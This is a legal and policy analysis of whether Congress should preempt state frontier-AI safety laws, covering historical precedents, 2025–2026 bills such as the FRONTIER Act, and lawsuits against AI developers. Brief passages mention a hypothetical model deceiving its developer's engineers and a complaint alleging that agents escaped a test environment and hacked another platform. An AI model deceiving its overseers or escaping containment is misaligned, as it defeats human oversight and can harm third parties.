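After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials worried that terrorists might blow up a chemical plant and release a toxic cloud. Congress debated security rules for years without passing them. Several states acted on their own, and in 2005 New Jersey imposed mandatory security standards on its plants. Some plants also had to consider whether they could switch to less dangerous chemicals or processes. In northern New Jersey, the danger crossed state lines because the wind could carry chlorine toward New York City.

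In October 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to set standards for high-risk chemical plants, but the law did not mention preemption. It also barred the department from rejecting a plant's security plan for lacking one particular measure, so the department could not require a plant to use safer chemicals, as a state could. The department first suggested that its rules might displace a wide range of state laws. Officials in New Jersey and their allies in Congress objected, and in December 2007 Congress allowed states to set stricter rules unless there was an "actual conflict" with the federal law.

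Chemical plant security is the best precedent for a federal floor on a national-security risk. Washington had the intelligence about terrorists, but Congress still let states demand more of the plants near their residents. This also gave the public some protection when the federal program's authority lapsed in July 2023, because state requirements stayed in force.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists were the first to restrict recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 leading researchers called for a pause in the riskiest experiments, partly because they feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. They met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to discuss safeguards. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that required stricter containment for experiments judged more dangerous. The guidelines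 bound researchers funded by the NIH but not private companies.

Harvard was then planning a laboratory for moderately risky experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In July 1976 the city council asked for a three-month moratorium on such work, which it later extended, and appointed a board of residents to study the danger. The board, which included few scientists, heard from both sides and recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. The council put those terms into an ordinance in February 1977.

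Other cities and a few states considered or passed their own rules, and many scientists feared a patchwork of regulations. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978. The main House bill would have displaced most local rules, while Senator Edward Kennedy's proposal would have given communities more room to set stricter ones. None of the bills passed. Researchers lobbied against heavy regulation, and new evidence suggested that the standard laboratory bacteria were unlikely to survive outside the lab. NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978.

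The patchwork did little lasting damage, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology. Local AI rules might not be as harmless, because Cambridge adopted the federal guidelines almost in full and the feared accidents did not happen. If the city had banned the research permanently, or if an engineered microbe had started an epidemic, Congress might well have acted.

### Did federal rules usually come first?

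Bullock concludes from these and similar histories that preemption "invariably" came after the federal government had decided how it wanted to regulate. Fu and Phillips-Robins, more cautiously, find that Congress has typically substituted federal rules for the state laws it preempted and has rarely taken over a whole policy area. They think Congress is most likely to act when conflicting state laws have started to multiply but are not yet entrenched.

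In the late 1980s, food companies feared having to follow different nutrition labeling rules in each state and asked for one national standard. State leaders feared that a national standard would be weak. As a compromise, Congress wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change.

*Attleboro* is the clearest exception, since Rhode Island lost its power when there was no federal regulation. But a court took that power away under the Commerce Clause, so the case is little evidence of how Congress behaves. The decision also helps explain why Congress acted in 1935.

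The strongest counterexample among statutes, which Fu and Phillips-Robins themselves discuss, is the 2016 federal act on labels for genetically modified food. A Vermont law requiring such labels took effect in July 2016. Less than a month later, President Barack Obama signed the federal act, which barred such state laws and promised a weaker national standard. The ban took effect at once, but the Agriculture Department did not finish its standard until December 2018, and companies did not have to comply until January 2022. As a result, no state or federal labeling requirement was in force for more than five years.

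This case fits both versions of the historical claim, because Congress had chosen a replacement before it displaced Vermont's law. The claim by itself therefore offers little protection against a gap in regulation. Congress could preempt SB 53 immediately, give an agency two years to write disclosure rules, and truthfully say that it had followed precedent. The delay mattered less for food, since most experts thought genetically modified ingredients posed no added risk. A five-year gap in frontier AI regulation could span several generations of models.

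Congress has also preempted state law without intending to replace it. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, with no federal tax in their place. Bullock considers this legitimate because Congress deliberately left a narrow, well-understood subject alone. By that test, the 2025 AI moratorium was unusual mainly for its breadth. But the tax ban also shows that a temporary measure can last, since Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016.

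### Is AI too fast for this process?

About half a century passed between the first homes with electric light and the Federal Power Act. Supporters of early preemption can fairly say that AI is advancing too quickly to allow that much time, and that today's divided Congress may be unable to pass a series of narrow laws. Bullock takes both points seriously but argues that haste makes the division of authority harder to get right. If Congress had barred states from regulating electricity in its first decade, he writes, federal officials would have ended up licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their power lines.

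Governments also acted quickly in some of these cases. Cambridge went from a moratorium to a permanent ordinance in seven months, and Congress responded to Vermont within weeks. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that Congress can therefore wait until a state adopts a rule that is both harmful and likely to spread. In September 2025, they saw no such rule for frontier models. The three state laws passed since then are too similar to change that judgment much, but a California cap on recursive self-improvement could.

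Waiting works less well when the danger is a catastrophe rather than a bad regulation. A legislature can repeal a costly audit requirement, but it cannot learn much from trial and error if the first serious error kills thousands of people. Nuclear power is the better guide, because Congress required licenses before companies had built any commercial reactors. That is a precedent for early federal safety rules, but not for removing state rules before deciding what should replace them.

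The nuclear precedent should worry anyone who wants preemption in order to speed up AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics blame the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for slowing innovation far more than safety requires. When one federal agency controls a whole industry, a company it turns down cannot try another state instead.

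## How would the bills in Congress divide authority?

In 2025, Congress first tried to block state AI laws without replacing them. Its more recent proposals would set federal rules for frontier developers, and differ mainly on whether states could add stricter ones. None of them has become law.

### From a moratorium to a federal standard

The House passed its moratorium in May 2025 as part of a large tax and spending bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or systems in interstate commerce, with exceptions for general laws and a few others. The Institute for Law & AI later described the measure as replacing state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

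Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority. Every provision of such a bill must affect federal money, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium as a condition on new broadband grants. A state could have kept its AI laws by giving up the grants. On June 29, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to exempt some laws, including those on children's online safety. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

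*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported on November 19 that Republican leaders were again promoting language to stop states from enforcing AI laws. They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Members of both parties objected, and the leaders dropped the idea in early December. President Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws days later.

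Congress received two more specific proposals in March 2026. The White House framework of March 20 urged Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, while letting them keep their general laws and control over their own use of AI. It also advised against creating a new federal AI regulator, so it offered little to replace the state frontier laws. Blackburn's discussion draft, released the same week, would have displaced state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but it would also have required those developers to adopt federal risk protocols and report to the Department of Homeland Security. Blackburn had helped defeat a moratorium on state AI laws that came without federal rules, and was now willing to displace some state laws in exchange for federal ones.

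### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4. For three years, it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on the use or deployment of models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year would have had to publish safety frameworks. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day.

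A document from Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized". It argued that Congress would take over standards for transparency, audits and whistleblowers, while state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce them. Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded only that the draft "could" preempt the three laws.

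The draft also applied to state laws that have little to do with catastrophe. According to Trahan, it would have displaced AB 2013, the California training-data law that xAI is challenging, and part of a California law on marking AI-generated content.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that it would replace the minimum standards set by state laws with a federal maximum. The Institute for Law & AI advised Congress not to pass the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

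### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Obernolte and Trahan moved in that direction seven weeks later, on July 23, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with two more sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill would preempt less state law than the June draft, but its preemption clause has no expiry date.

The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

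- disclosure of information about catastrophic risk;
- outside audits and verification of how developers manage that risk;
- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and decide which systems their own agencies buy. The bill also leaves general laws in force. It does not list whistleblower protection among the subjects it displaces, so California's and Illinois's whistleblower rules would probably survive.

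The federal duties would be stricter than the state ones in some respects. A developer would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. Current state laws normally require a report of either event only if someone was killed or injured. Large developers would also need a yearly outside audit of whether they had followed their own safety frameworks, much as Illinois will require from 2028.

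The bill adds a more demanding check for the largest companies, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. The organization would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were good enough. Illinois does not require its auditors to decide this. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is difficult to judge because experts disagree about the chance of mass death, and even a very small chance could outweigh a large and fairly certain commercial benefit.

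The commerce secretary could suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and then challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, D.C.

This procedure would also limit the president, because it would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, and send every order to Congress within three days. An official could no longer issue a secret and open-ended order because of such a risk. The rule might still not cover an export order based on espionage or a lesser danger.

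States would lose much of their power to write rules but could help enforce the federal ones. A state attorney general who opted in could receive incident reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The state's case would pause if the U.S. attorney general sued over the same violations. Under this bill, Texas would gain access to reports about the example developer's training there, which it cannot now demand.

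Nat Purser of the AI auditing group AVERI called the bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" and welcomed its narrower preemption, according to Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press statements. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the consumer group Public Knowledge also came to support the bill after the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause.

### Gaps in the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause

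The word "new" could cause a lawsuit. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because they predate the federal law. A developer would reply that "new" means additional to the federal duties, and that a ban on enforcing state laws makes little sense if it spares every existing one. The developer has the better argument, and the sponsors' summary supports it, but judges apply the statute's text and give such summaries limited weight. Congress could settle the question by deleting the word or naming a cutoff date.

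A second problem is that the clause displaces state rules for more companies than the bill regulates. The bill counts a developer as "large" only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and has more than $50 million in revenue. Suppose a company earns $600 million a year and has spent $300 million on AI development over those three years, including the cost of training one frontier model. Illinois law would require it to have an audit. The FRONTIER Act would displace that requirement without requiring a federal audit.

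The bill would also leave a gap for small specialized models. Its preemption clause applies to developers of any AI model, while the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. A state could not make the developer of a smaller biology model disclose the model's catastrophic risks, even though federal law would require nothing of that developer. When he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom warned that such models could be dangerous. The Commerce Department could not close the gap, because the bill lets it raise the thresholds but not lower them.

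The clause also does not cover some of the strictest rules a state might adopt. It covers disclosure rules, audits and incident reports, but not emergency shutdown orders or the cap on recursive self-improvement that California's November recommendations propose. The bill's exclusive procedure for suspending models binds federal officials, not states. Another provision saves state laws on AI use only if they impose no substantive obligations on model development. A developer could cite it against these stricter rules, but it limits an exception and does not itself forbid anything.

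A court might still find conflict preemption if, for example, California shut down a model that the commerce secretary had investigated and allowed. Without such a conflict, the bill could stop Illinois from requiring an audit while leaving California free to limit research. The sponsors probably did not intend that result. The bill would need broader wording to protect developers from California's proposals.

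### The Senate draft and the November proposals

Senators were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that members of both parties might introduce it the following week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters account of its terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The federal government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had not published text showing how many.

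These terms resemble the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 more than the laws that California, New York and Illinois later passed. A duty of care would let a court judge a developer's safeguards, whereas those laws mainly hold a developer to the safeguards it has chosen.

Cruz, Senate Majority Leader John Thune (R-S.D.), and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minn.) were negotiating but had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. In October, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that also gave the federal government a testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

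Outside groups pressed for federal minimum standards that states could exceed. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked for mandatory safety standards set by government, with independent audits. The coalition warned Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

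Two House proposals took up that idea on November 19. Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act that would make its federal standard a minimum that states could exceed. In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, she promised to release the full text later. It is unclear whether Obernolte, who has long favored preemption, supports the change.

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) released the other proposal, an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy stressed that Utah and other states could set their own safeguards, so support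 for state authority does not come only from Democrats.

### Illinois's audit under each proposal

The table shows what each proposal would do to Illinois's yearly audit requirement.

| Proposal | Would the Illinois audit survive? | Federal replacement |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | No, until 2035 | None |
| Senate moratorium, June 2025 | Only if Illinois gave up the new broadband money | None |
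| Defense bill language, late 2025 | Unclear, since Congress adopted no text | Unclear |
| White House framework, March 2026 | No | No audit proposed |
| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | Probably not | Risk protocols and reports to Homeland Security |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Probably not, for three years | Federal audit standards |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 | Probably not, with no end date | Yearly compliance audit, plus twice-yearly assessments of the largest developers |
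| Senate draft, September 2026 | Probably not, but no public text | Duty of care and power to block models; testing still in dispute |
| Updated FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Yes | Depends on the full text |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Yes | Outside checks, with details to come |

The July FRONTIER Act would require nearly the same audit of the example developer as Illinois does, if the developer had spent $1 billion on AI over three years. The two share a compliance test, a ban on financial ties and a 30-day publication deadline. For this developer, preemption would change who writes and enforces the audit rules much more than it would change the audit.

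Under a federal floor, the developer might still need only one audit, because Illinois can designate a comparable federal standard in place of its own rules. The July bill's rules look close enough to qualify. If the final version kept those rules, Illinois could accept the federal audit and still have the power to demand more later.

### Floor or ceiling

The choice between a floor and a ceiling matters most after Congress has acted. Suppose auditors discover in 2029 that companies are passing their audits with weak safeguards. Illinois could require a stricter test within months if the federal law were a floor. If it were a ceiling, the state would have to persuade Congress or a federal agency to act, and people in every state would have to wait for the stricter test.

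A ceiling would let developers plan around one set of rules. This would help them little while the state laws are nearly identical, but much more if California required one kind of safety test and New York another. A floor would not prevent such a conflict.

Nor would a floor protect stricter state laws from claims under the dormant Commerce Clause, unless Congress also clearly consented to those laws.

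### "Development" and "use"

Most of the proposals would give the federal government control over how companies build models and leave the states to control how people use them.

Many safety rules, however, concern both development and deployment. Suppose a state requires any chatbot offered to its residents to refuse requests for help making a pathogen. The state would call this a deployment rule, but the developer would answer that it has to train the model to refuse, so the state is regulating development. Under the June draft, the result might depend on whether a filter added after training could satisfy the rule.

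The frontier statutes also mix rules on development with rules on deployment. If the June draft had passed, New York could have argued that at least its requirement for a transparency report when a developer releases a model concerned deployment and should survive.

The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this dispute by listing the subjects on which it displaces state law, because a judge can usually tell whether a law requires, for example, an audit. But a list leaves out whatever its drafters did not anticipate, such as a cap on recursive self-improvement.

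The *Murphy* problem matters less, because Congress can avoid it by wording the clause as a protection for developers.

### Expiry dates

Preemption usually doesn't repeal a state law, so the state can enforce it again when the federal ban ends. If the June draft had taken effect on January 1, 2027, its ban would have expired on January 1, 2030. Illinois would have lost its audits for 2028 and 2029 but could then have resumed them without passing a new law.

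When a three-year ban expired, Congress would have to decide again, with better evidence about the federal rules. Developers would have less certainty, because they might adjust to the federal rules just as the state laws returned. Congress might also extend the ban, as it repeatedly did with the ban on internet access taxes.

The permanent clause in the July FRONTIER Act shifts the burden to supporters of state authority, who would need a new act of Congress to restore it even if the federal program worked badly. This requirement gives a considerable advantage to whichever side the law initially favors.

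### If the federal agency does not act

The July FRONTIER Act could leave a gap between the end of state rules and the start of federal ones, as the federal law on genetically modified food did. The bill sets no separate starting date for preemption, so its ban on state rules would apply immediately, while its federal duties begin at different times.

| Federal duty | When it begins | Could inaction by the Commerce Department prevent it? |
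|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports on new models | Immediately | No |
| Safety framework | Within one year | No, but the minimum requirements would be missing |
| Yearly compliance audit | Within one year | No |
| Ordinary incident reports | When the department opens a reporting system, due within 180 days | Probably |
| Assessments of the very largest developers | Within one year after the department licenses a suitable assessor | Yes |

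If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, California would immediately lose most of its power to enforce SB 53's disclosure and reporting rules. Developers would not have to publish a federal framework until July 1, 2028. In the meantime they might leave their existing frameworks in place, but no law would require it. Illinois's 2028 audits would never begin, and the federal ones could start up to six months later.

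If a model deceived its developer's engineers in September 2027, the developer might have nobody to report it to, because the states could no longer demand a report and the department would have until late December to open its reporting system. The bill makes an exception for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which the developer must report to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

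The assessments are the most vulnerable part of the bill. The department must write licensing rules within 180 days, but it could miss that deadline or approve no assessors because none are independent enough. In either case, the duty on the largest developers would not start. Someone could sue to make the department act, but a court order to write rules would not ensure that qualified assessors exist. Commerce missed its deadlines under the president's order on state AI laws, although a statutory deadline would have more force.

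Congress could solve this problem by delaying preemption instead of hurrying the agency. The bill could keep each state duty enforceable until the matching federal duty takes effect. California would continue to require incident reports until the federal reporting system opened, and Illinois would continue to require audits until the federal ones began. Developers who wanted relief from state law would have a reason to help the federal program start on time. Under the November floor, the states would not have to give up their rules, so a slow agency would do much less harm.

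### Votes in the new Congress

An ordinary bill needs a majority in the House, which is 218 votes if every member takes part. In the Senate, opponents can usually block it unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. The president can then sign or veto it, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. A budget bill avoids the 60-vote requirement, but detailed safety rules would be hard to include because they do not mainly concern federal money.

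Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Democratic leaders will decide which bills get committee hearings and votes, and Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee. A moratorium without federal rules, already unpopular in 2025, now has very little chance of passing.

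A Democratic majority does not guarantee a federal floor either. Trump has sought to limit state AI laws since 2025 and could veto a bill that preserved them. Senate Republicans could block such a bill if Democrats had fewer than 60 votes. Positions also do not strictly follow party lines. Three Democrats sponsored the July FRONTIER Act, which has a permanent preemption clause, and a Republican helped write the SAFE AI Act outline.

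The most plausible compromise would override a short list of state duties, perhaps for a few years, once equivalent federal duties were in force. Developers would follow one set of disclosure and audit rules, and states would keep each safeguard until a federal one replaced it. Supporters of a federal floor would have to accept that states could not require stricter audits during that period.

The states keep their authority by default until both parties agree on legislation. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1, and the new Congress begins two days later. If H.R. 9925 hasn't passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that Democrats were turning their attention to AI's most serious dangers. There was no sign by that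 date that Congress had passed any of the 2026 proposals, or that the sponsors of the two November plans had formally introduced them.

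## Would federal preemption stop lawsuits under general state law?

Federal preemption would probably not stop most lawsuits over deception and past injuries, because most proposals in Congress exempt "generally applicable" state law. It would be more likely to stop a court order that used such law to control how developers train models. Suits now in state courts seek both remedies for deception or past injuries and orders controlling training. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and in November four nonprofits asked a California judge to halt frontier development at five companies.

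### How general law governs AI

Suppose the example developer's model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers in Texas, and patients die. Texas has no frontier statute, but the families could sue for negligence, arguing that the developer failed to take reasonable care when it released the model without testing its hacking ability. They could also claim product liability, which covers defective designs and missing warnings. The state could claim public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a public right such as safety. If the developer had advertised the model as secure, the attorney general could sue under the state's consumer-protection law, which bans deceptive business practices.

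These laws have no computing threshold, and juries mostly apply them after someone is hurt. Plaintiffs also face serious obstacles. If a criminal misused the model, a court might hold only the criminal responsible. In suits over chatbots and suicide or violence, developers have argued that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, and that they owe no duty of care to users who turn to it for therapy. Just Security accuses the industry of opposing AI statutes by saying general law is enough, then arguing in court that general law does not apply. If Congress preempted AI statutes because it trusted general law to fill the gap, a few rulings accepting these defenses could leave it unfilled.

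### Injury suits and federal safety rules

Damages suits can survive even where only the federal government may regulate safety. In 1974, plutonium from an Oklahoma fuel plant contaminated Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at the plant. After she died in a car crash, her father sued the operator, and a jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held in *Pacific Gas* (1983) that only the federal government could regulate radiation safety. A year later, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, it held, five to four, that federal law did not preempt the punitive award. Justice White conceded that large awards pressure a plant's operator to meet state standards, but concluded that Congress had accepted that effect when it left tort suits available. The dissenters thought that punishing a company was a way of regulating it.

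In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court found a suit preempted even though the federal statute had a savings clause. Alexis Geier sued after she was hurt crashing a 1987 Honda that had no airbag. Under the savings clause, meeting federal safety standards did not exempt a carmaker from common-law liability. The Court held, five to four, that this clause kept the express preemption clause from blocking the suit but did not rule out conflict preemption. Federal officials had deliberately let carmakers choose among airbags, automatic seatbelts and other devices, and a verdict requiring airbags would have taken away that choice. Similarly, even if an AI act saved "all tort law," a jury might not be able to hold a developer liable for choosing one of two safeguards if a federal agency had deliberately allowed either.

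The outcome also depends on whether federal law left the company free to do what state law required. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost her forearm after a clinic's injection of an anti-nausea drug caused gangrene. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug's label, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Court upheld her verdict against the drug's maker, six to three, because the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for FDA approval. Congress also had not expressly preempted such suits.

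In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked, eight to one, a suit over a catheter that burst during Charles Riegel's heart procedure. Congress had barred state requirements for medical devices that differed from federal ones or added to them, and the manufacturer could not change the approved design without the FDA's consent. The Court still left patients free to sue a company that had broken the federal rules.

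### What *Durnell* adds

In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), a case about the lack of a cancer warning on the weedkiller Roundup, the US Supreme Court relied heavily on *Riegel*. John Durnell had used Roundup for about 20 years before he developed cancer, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, treated the duty that the jury had enforced as a state labeling "requirement" that differed from the federal one, because Monsanto had to use the EPA-approved label. Durnell argued that Missouri and federal law both demanded adequate warnings. Kavanaugh rejected that argument as made at "far too high a level of generality", since the EPA had specifically decided that no cancer warning was needed.

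The decision has limits. The jury had already rejected Durnell's claims of negligence and defective design, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims*, so the justices considered only the failure-to-warn claim. Kavanaugh noted that a state could still ban a pesticide outright. He also distinguished an earlier case in which farmers had sued over whether a pesticide worked, a question the EPA had not reviewed.

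*Durnell* gives AI developers little help today, because no federal agency approves frontier models and no statute contains a clause for them like the one for pesticides. If Congress created an approval system and copied the pesticide clause, one federal decision could block failure-to-warn suits in every state. But the protection would probably cover only risks the agency had examined. For example, a federal review of a model's biological weapons risks should not block a suit over the model's effect on a depressed teenager.

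### *Suncor* and harm from nationwide conduct

A pending climate case may be more informative about suits under state law over conduct that takes place mostly outside the state. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon Mobil and Suncor in 2018 for nuisance, trespass and other wrongs, seeking compensation for local damage from climate change. Colorado's highest court voted 5–2 in May 2025 to let the tort claims proceed, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

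The companies appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, which heard the case on October 5, 2026. According to Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, their lawyer argued that the Constitution's structure stops a state from regulating or hearing suits over conduct outside its borders, even if it causes harm within the state. Justice Kagan asked where the precedent for that was. Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that people often sue in their own state over harm from conduct elsewhere. Justice Kavanaugh was more sympathetic to the companies and described a "wall of precedents" limiting the states' role in interstate pollution.

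The justices may not decide the main question. Several doubted that the Court had jurisdiction, because Boulder's case has not reached trial. Justice Alito is not taking part, so a 4–4 tie is also possible. A tie or a dismissal would leave the Colorado decision in place without setting a national precedent. The Court did not appear to have ruled by early December. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *Climate Change and State Authority*, expected a ruling before July 2027. Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, counts more than two dozen similar claims that may depend on the ruling.

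If the oil companies win on their broadest theory, OpenAI could use it against any state that sues over training done in California. If they win because of the Clean Air Act or special federal rules on interstate pollution, the ruling would matter much less, since neither covers AI. Boulder wants money for local damage, but the AI suits also seek orders telling companies what to do, so even a victory for Boulder would not settle whether federal law blocks those orders.

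### What counts as "generally applicable"?

A ban on deceptive advertising is clearly a general law because it covers breakfast cereal as well as chatbots, while SB 53 clearly is not. Many laws fall in between, such as some states' requirements that employers check automated hiring tools for racial or gender bias. These laws apply an old rule against discrimination, but their text is about AI. Just Security notes that "generally applicable" has no history in preemption statutes and probably comes from constitutional doctrines such as religious freedom, where courts ask whether a law singles out religious conduct.

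The White House wants to preserve general state laws and keep states from regulating AI development, but these aims conflict when a state uses a general law to control training. Suppose Nebraska proves that a developer deceived consumers about safety, and a judge orders the developer not to train new models until it passes certain tests. The order would regulate AI development even though it enforces a general statute.

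The Supreme Court considered a similar question about airlines. In the late 1980s, state attorneys general tried to regulate airline fare advertising under ordinary consumer-protection laws, arguing that Congress had displaced only laws written specifically for airlines. The Court rejected that argument in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992). Justice Scalia saw little reason to tolerate state interference just because it came through the "particularized application of a general statute". Three years later, in *American Airlines v. Wolens*, the Court blocked consumer-fraud claims over a frequent-flyer program but let customers sue the airline for breaking its own promises.

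States would have a better argument under an AI act that expressly exempted general laws, which the airline statute did not. But developers could still cite *Morales* and *Durnell* to argue that judges should consider the specific duty a ruling would impose as well as the statute behind it. Congress could prevent much of this litigation by specifying whether the exemption covers only damages and penalties or also court orders about model training.

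### The eight states' suits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. All but Arizona's Kris Mayes are Republicans. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, the states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing and letting harm to minors spread.

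Arizona relies entirely on consumer-protection law. It accuses OpenAI of making false statements about safety and suitability for teenagers, hiding design features that make users dependent, and offering unlicensed medical and legal advice. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers. Arkansas adds claims for negligence, public nuisance, defective design and violations of its children's online privacy law.

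The states want civil penalties, deletion of data, and injunctions that could halt advanced testing until OpenAI adopts specific safeguards. They filed separately in the hope of putting the cases before local juries. The penalties are a conventional remedy if a state can prove that OpenAI misled its residents. The injunctions are much more ambitious, since OpenAI does much of its work in California and eight judges could each demand different safeguards for the same test. A judge could avoid that problem by forbidding only the safety claims that OpenAI cannot support.

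### The nonprofits' suit to halt frontier development

Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from autonomously researching such systems.

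Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. It also quotes warnings from the defendants, including Anthropic, which had just told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These warnings are good evidence of danger, but they do not establish that anyone broke the law.

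California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" and "unfair" business practices. A practice is unlawful under this law only if it violates some other law. The plaintiffs might be able to cite hacking statutes for the escaped agents. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices that the complaint calls unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. No statute forbids either. The plaintiffs might do better to call these practices unfair, because that standard is vaguer and gives judges more discretion.

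The plaintiffs also need standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue. Since 2004, California has required private plaintiffs under this law to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, and a fear of extinction does not meet that requirement. However, in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's highest court held that an organization can qualify if it spent staff time responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission, not counting the cost of the lawsuit. The nonprofits could point to work they did in response to models already in use, but they would have a harder time showing a loss caused by a model that nobody has built. Federal courts are stricter. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a group cannot create standing merely by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions, so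 the plaintiffs have good reason to stay in state court.

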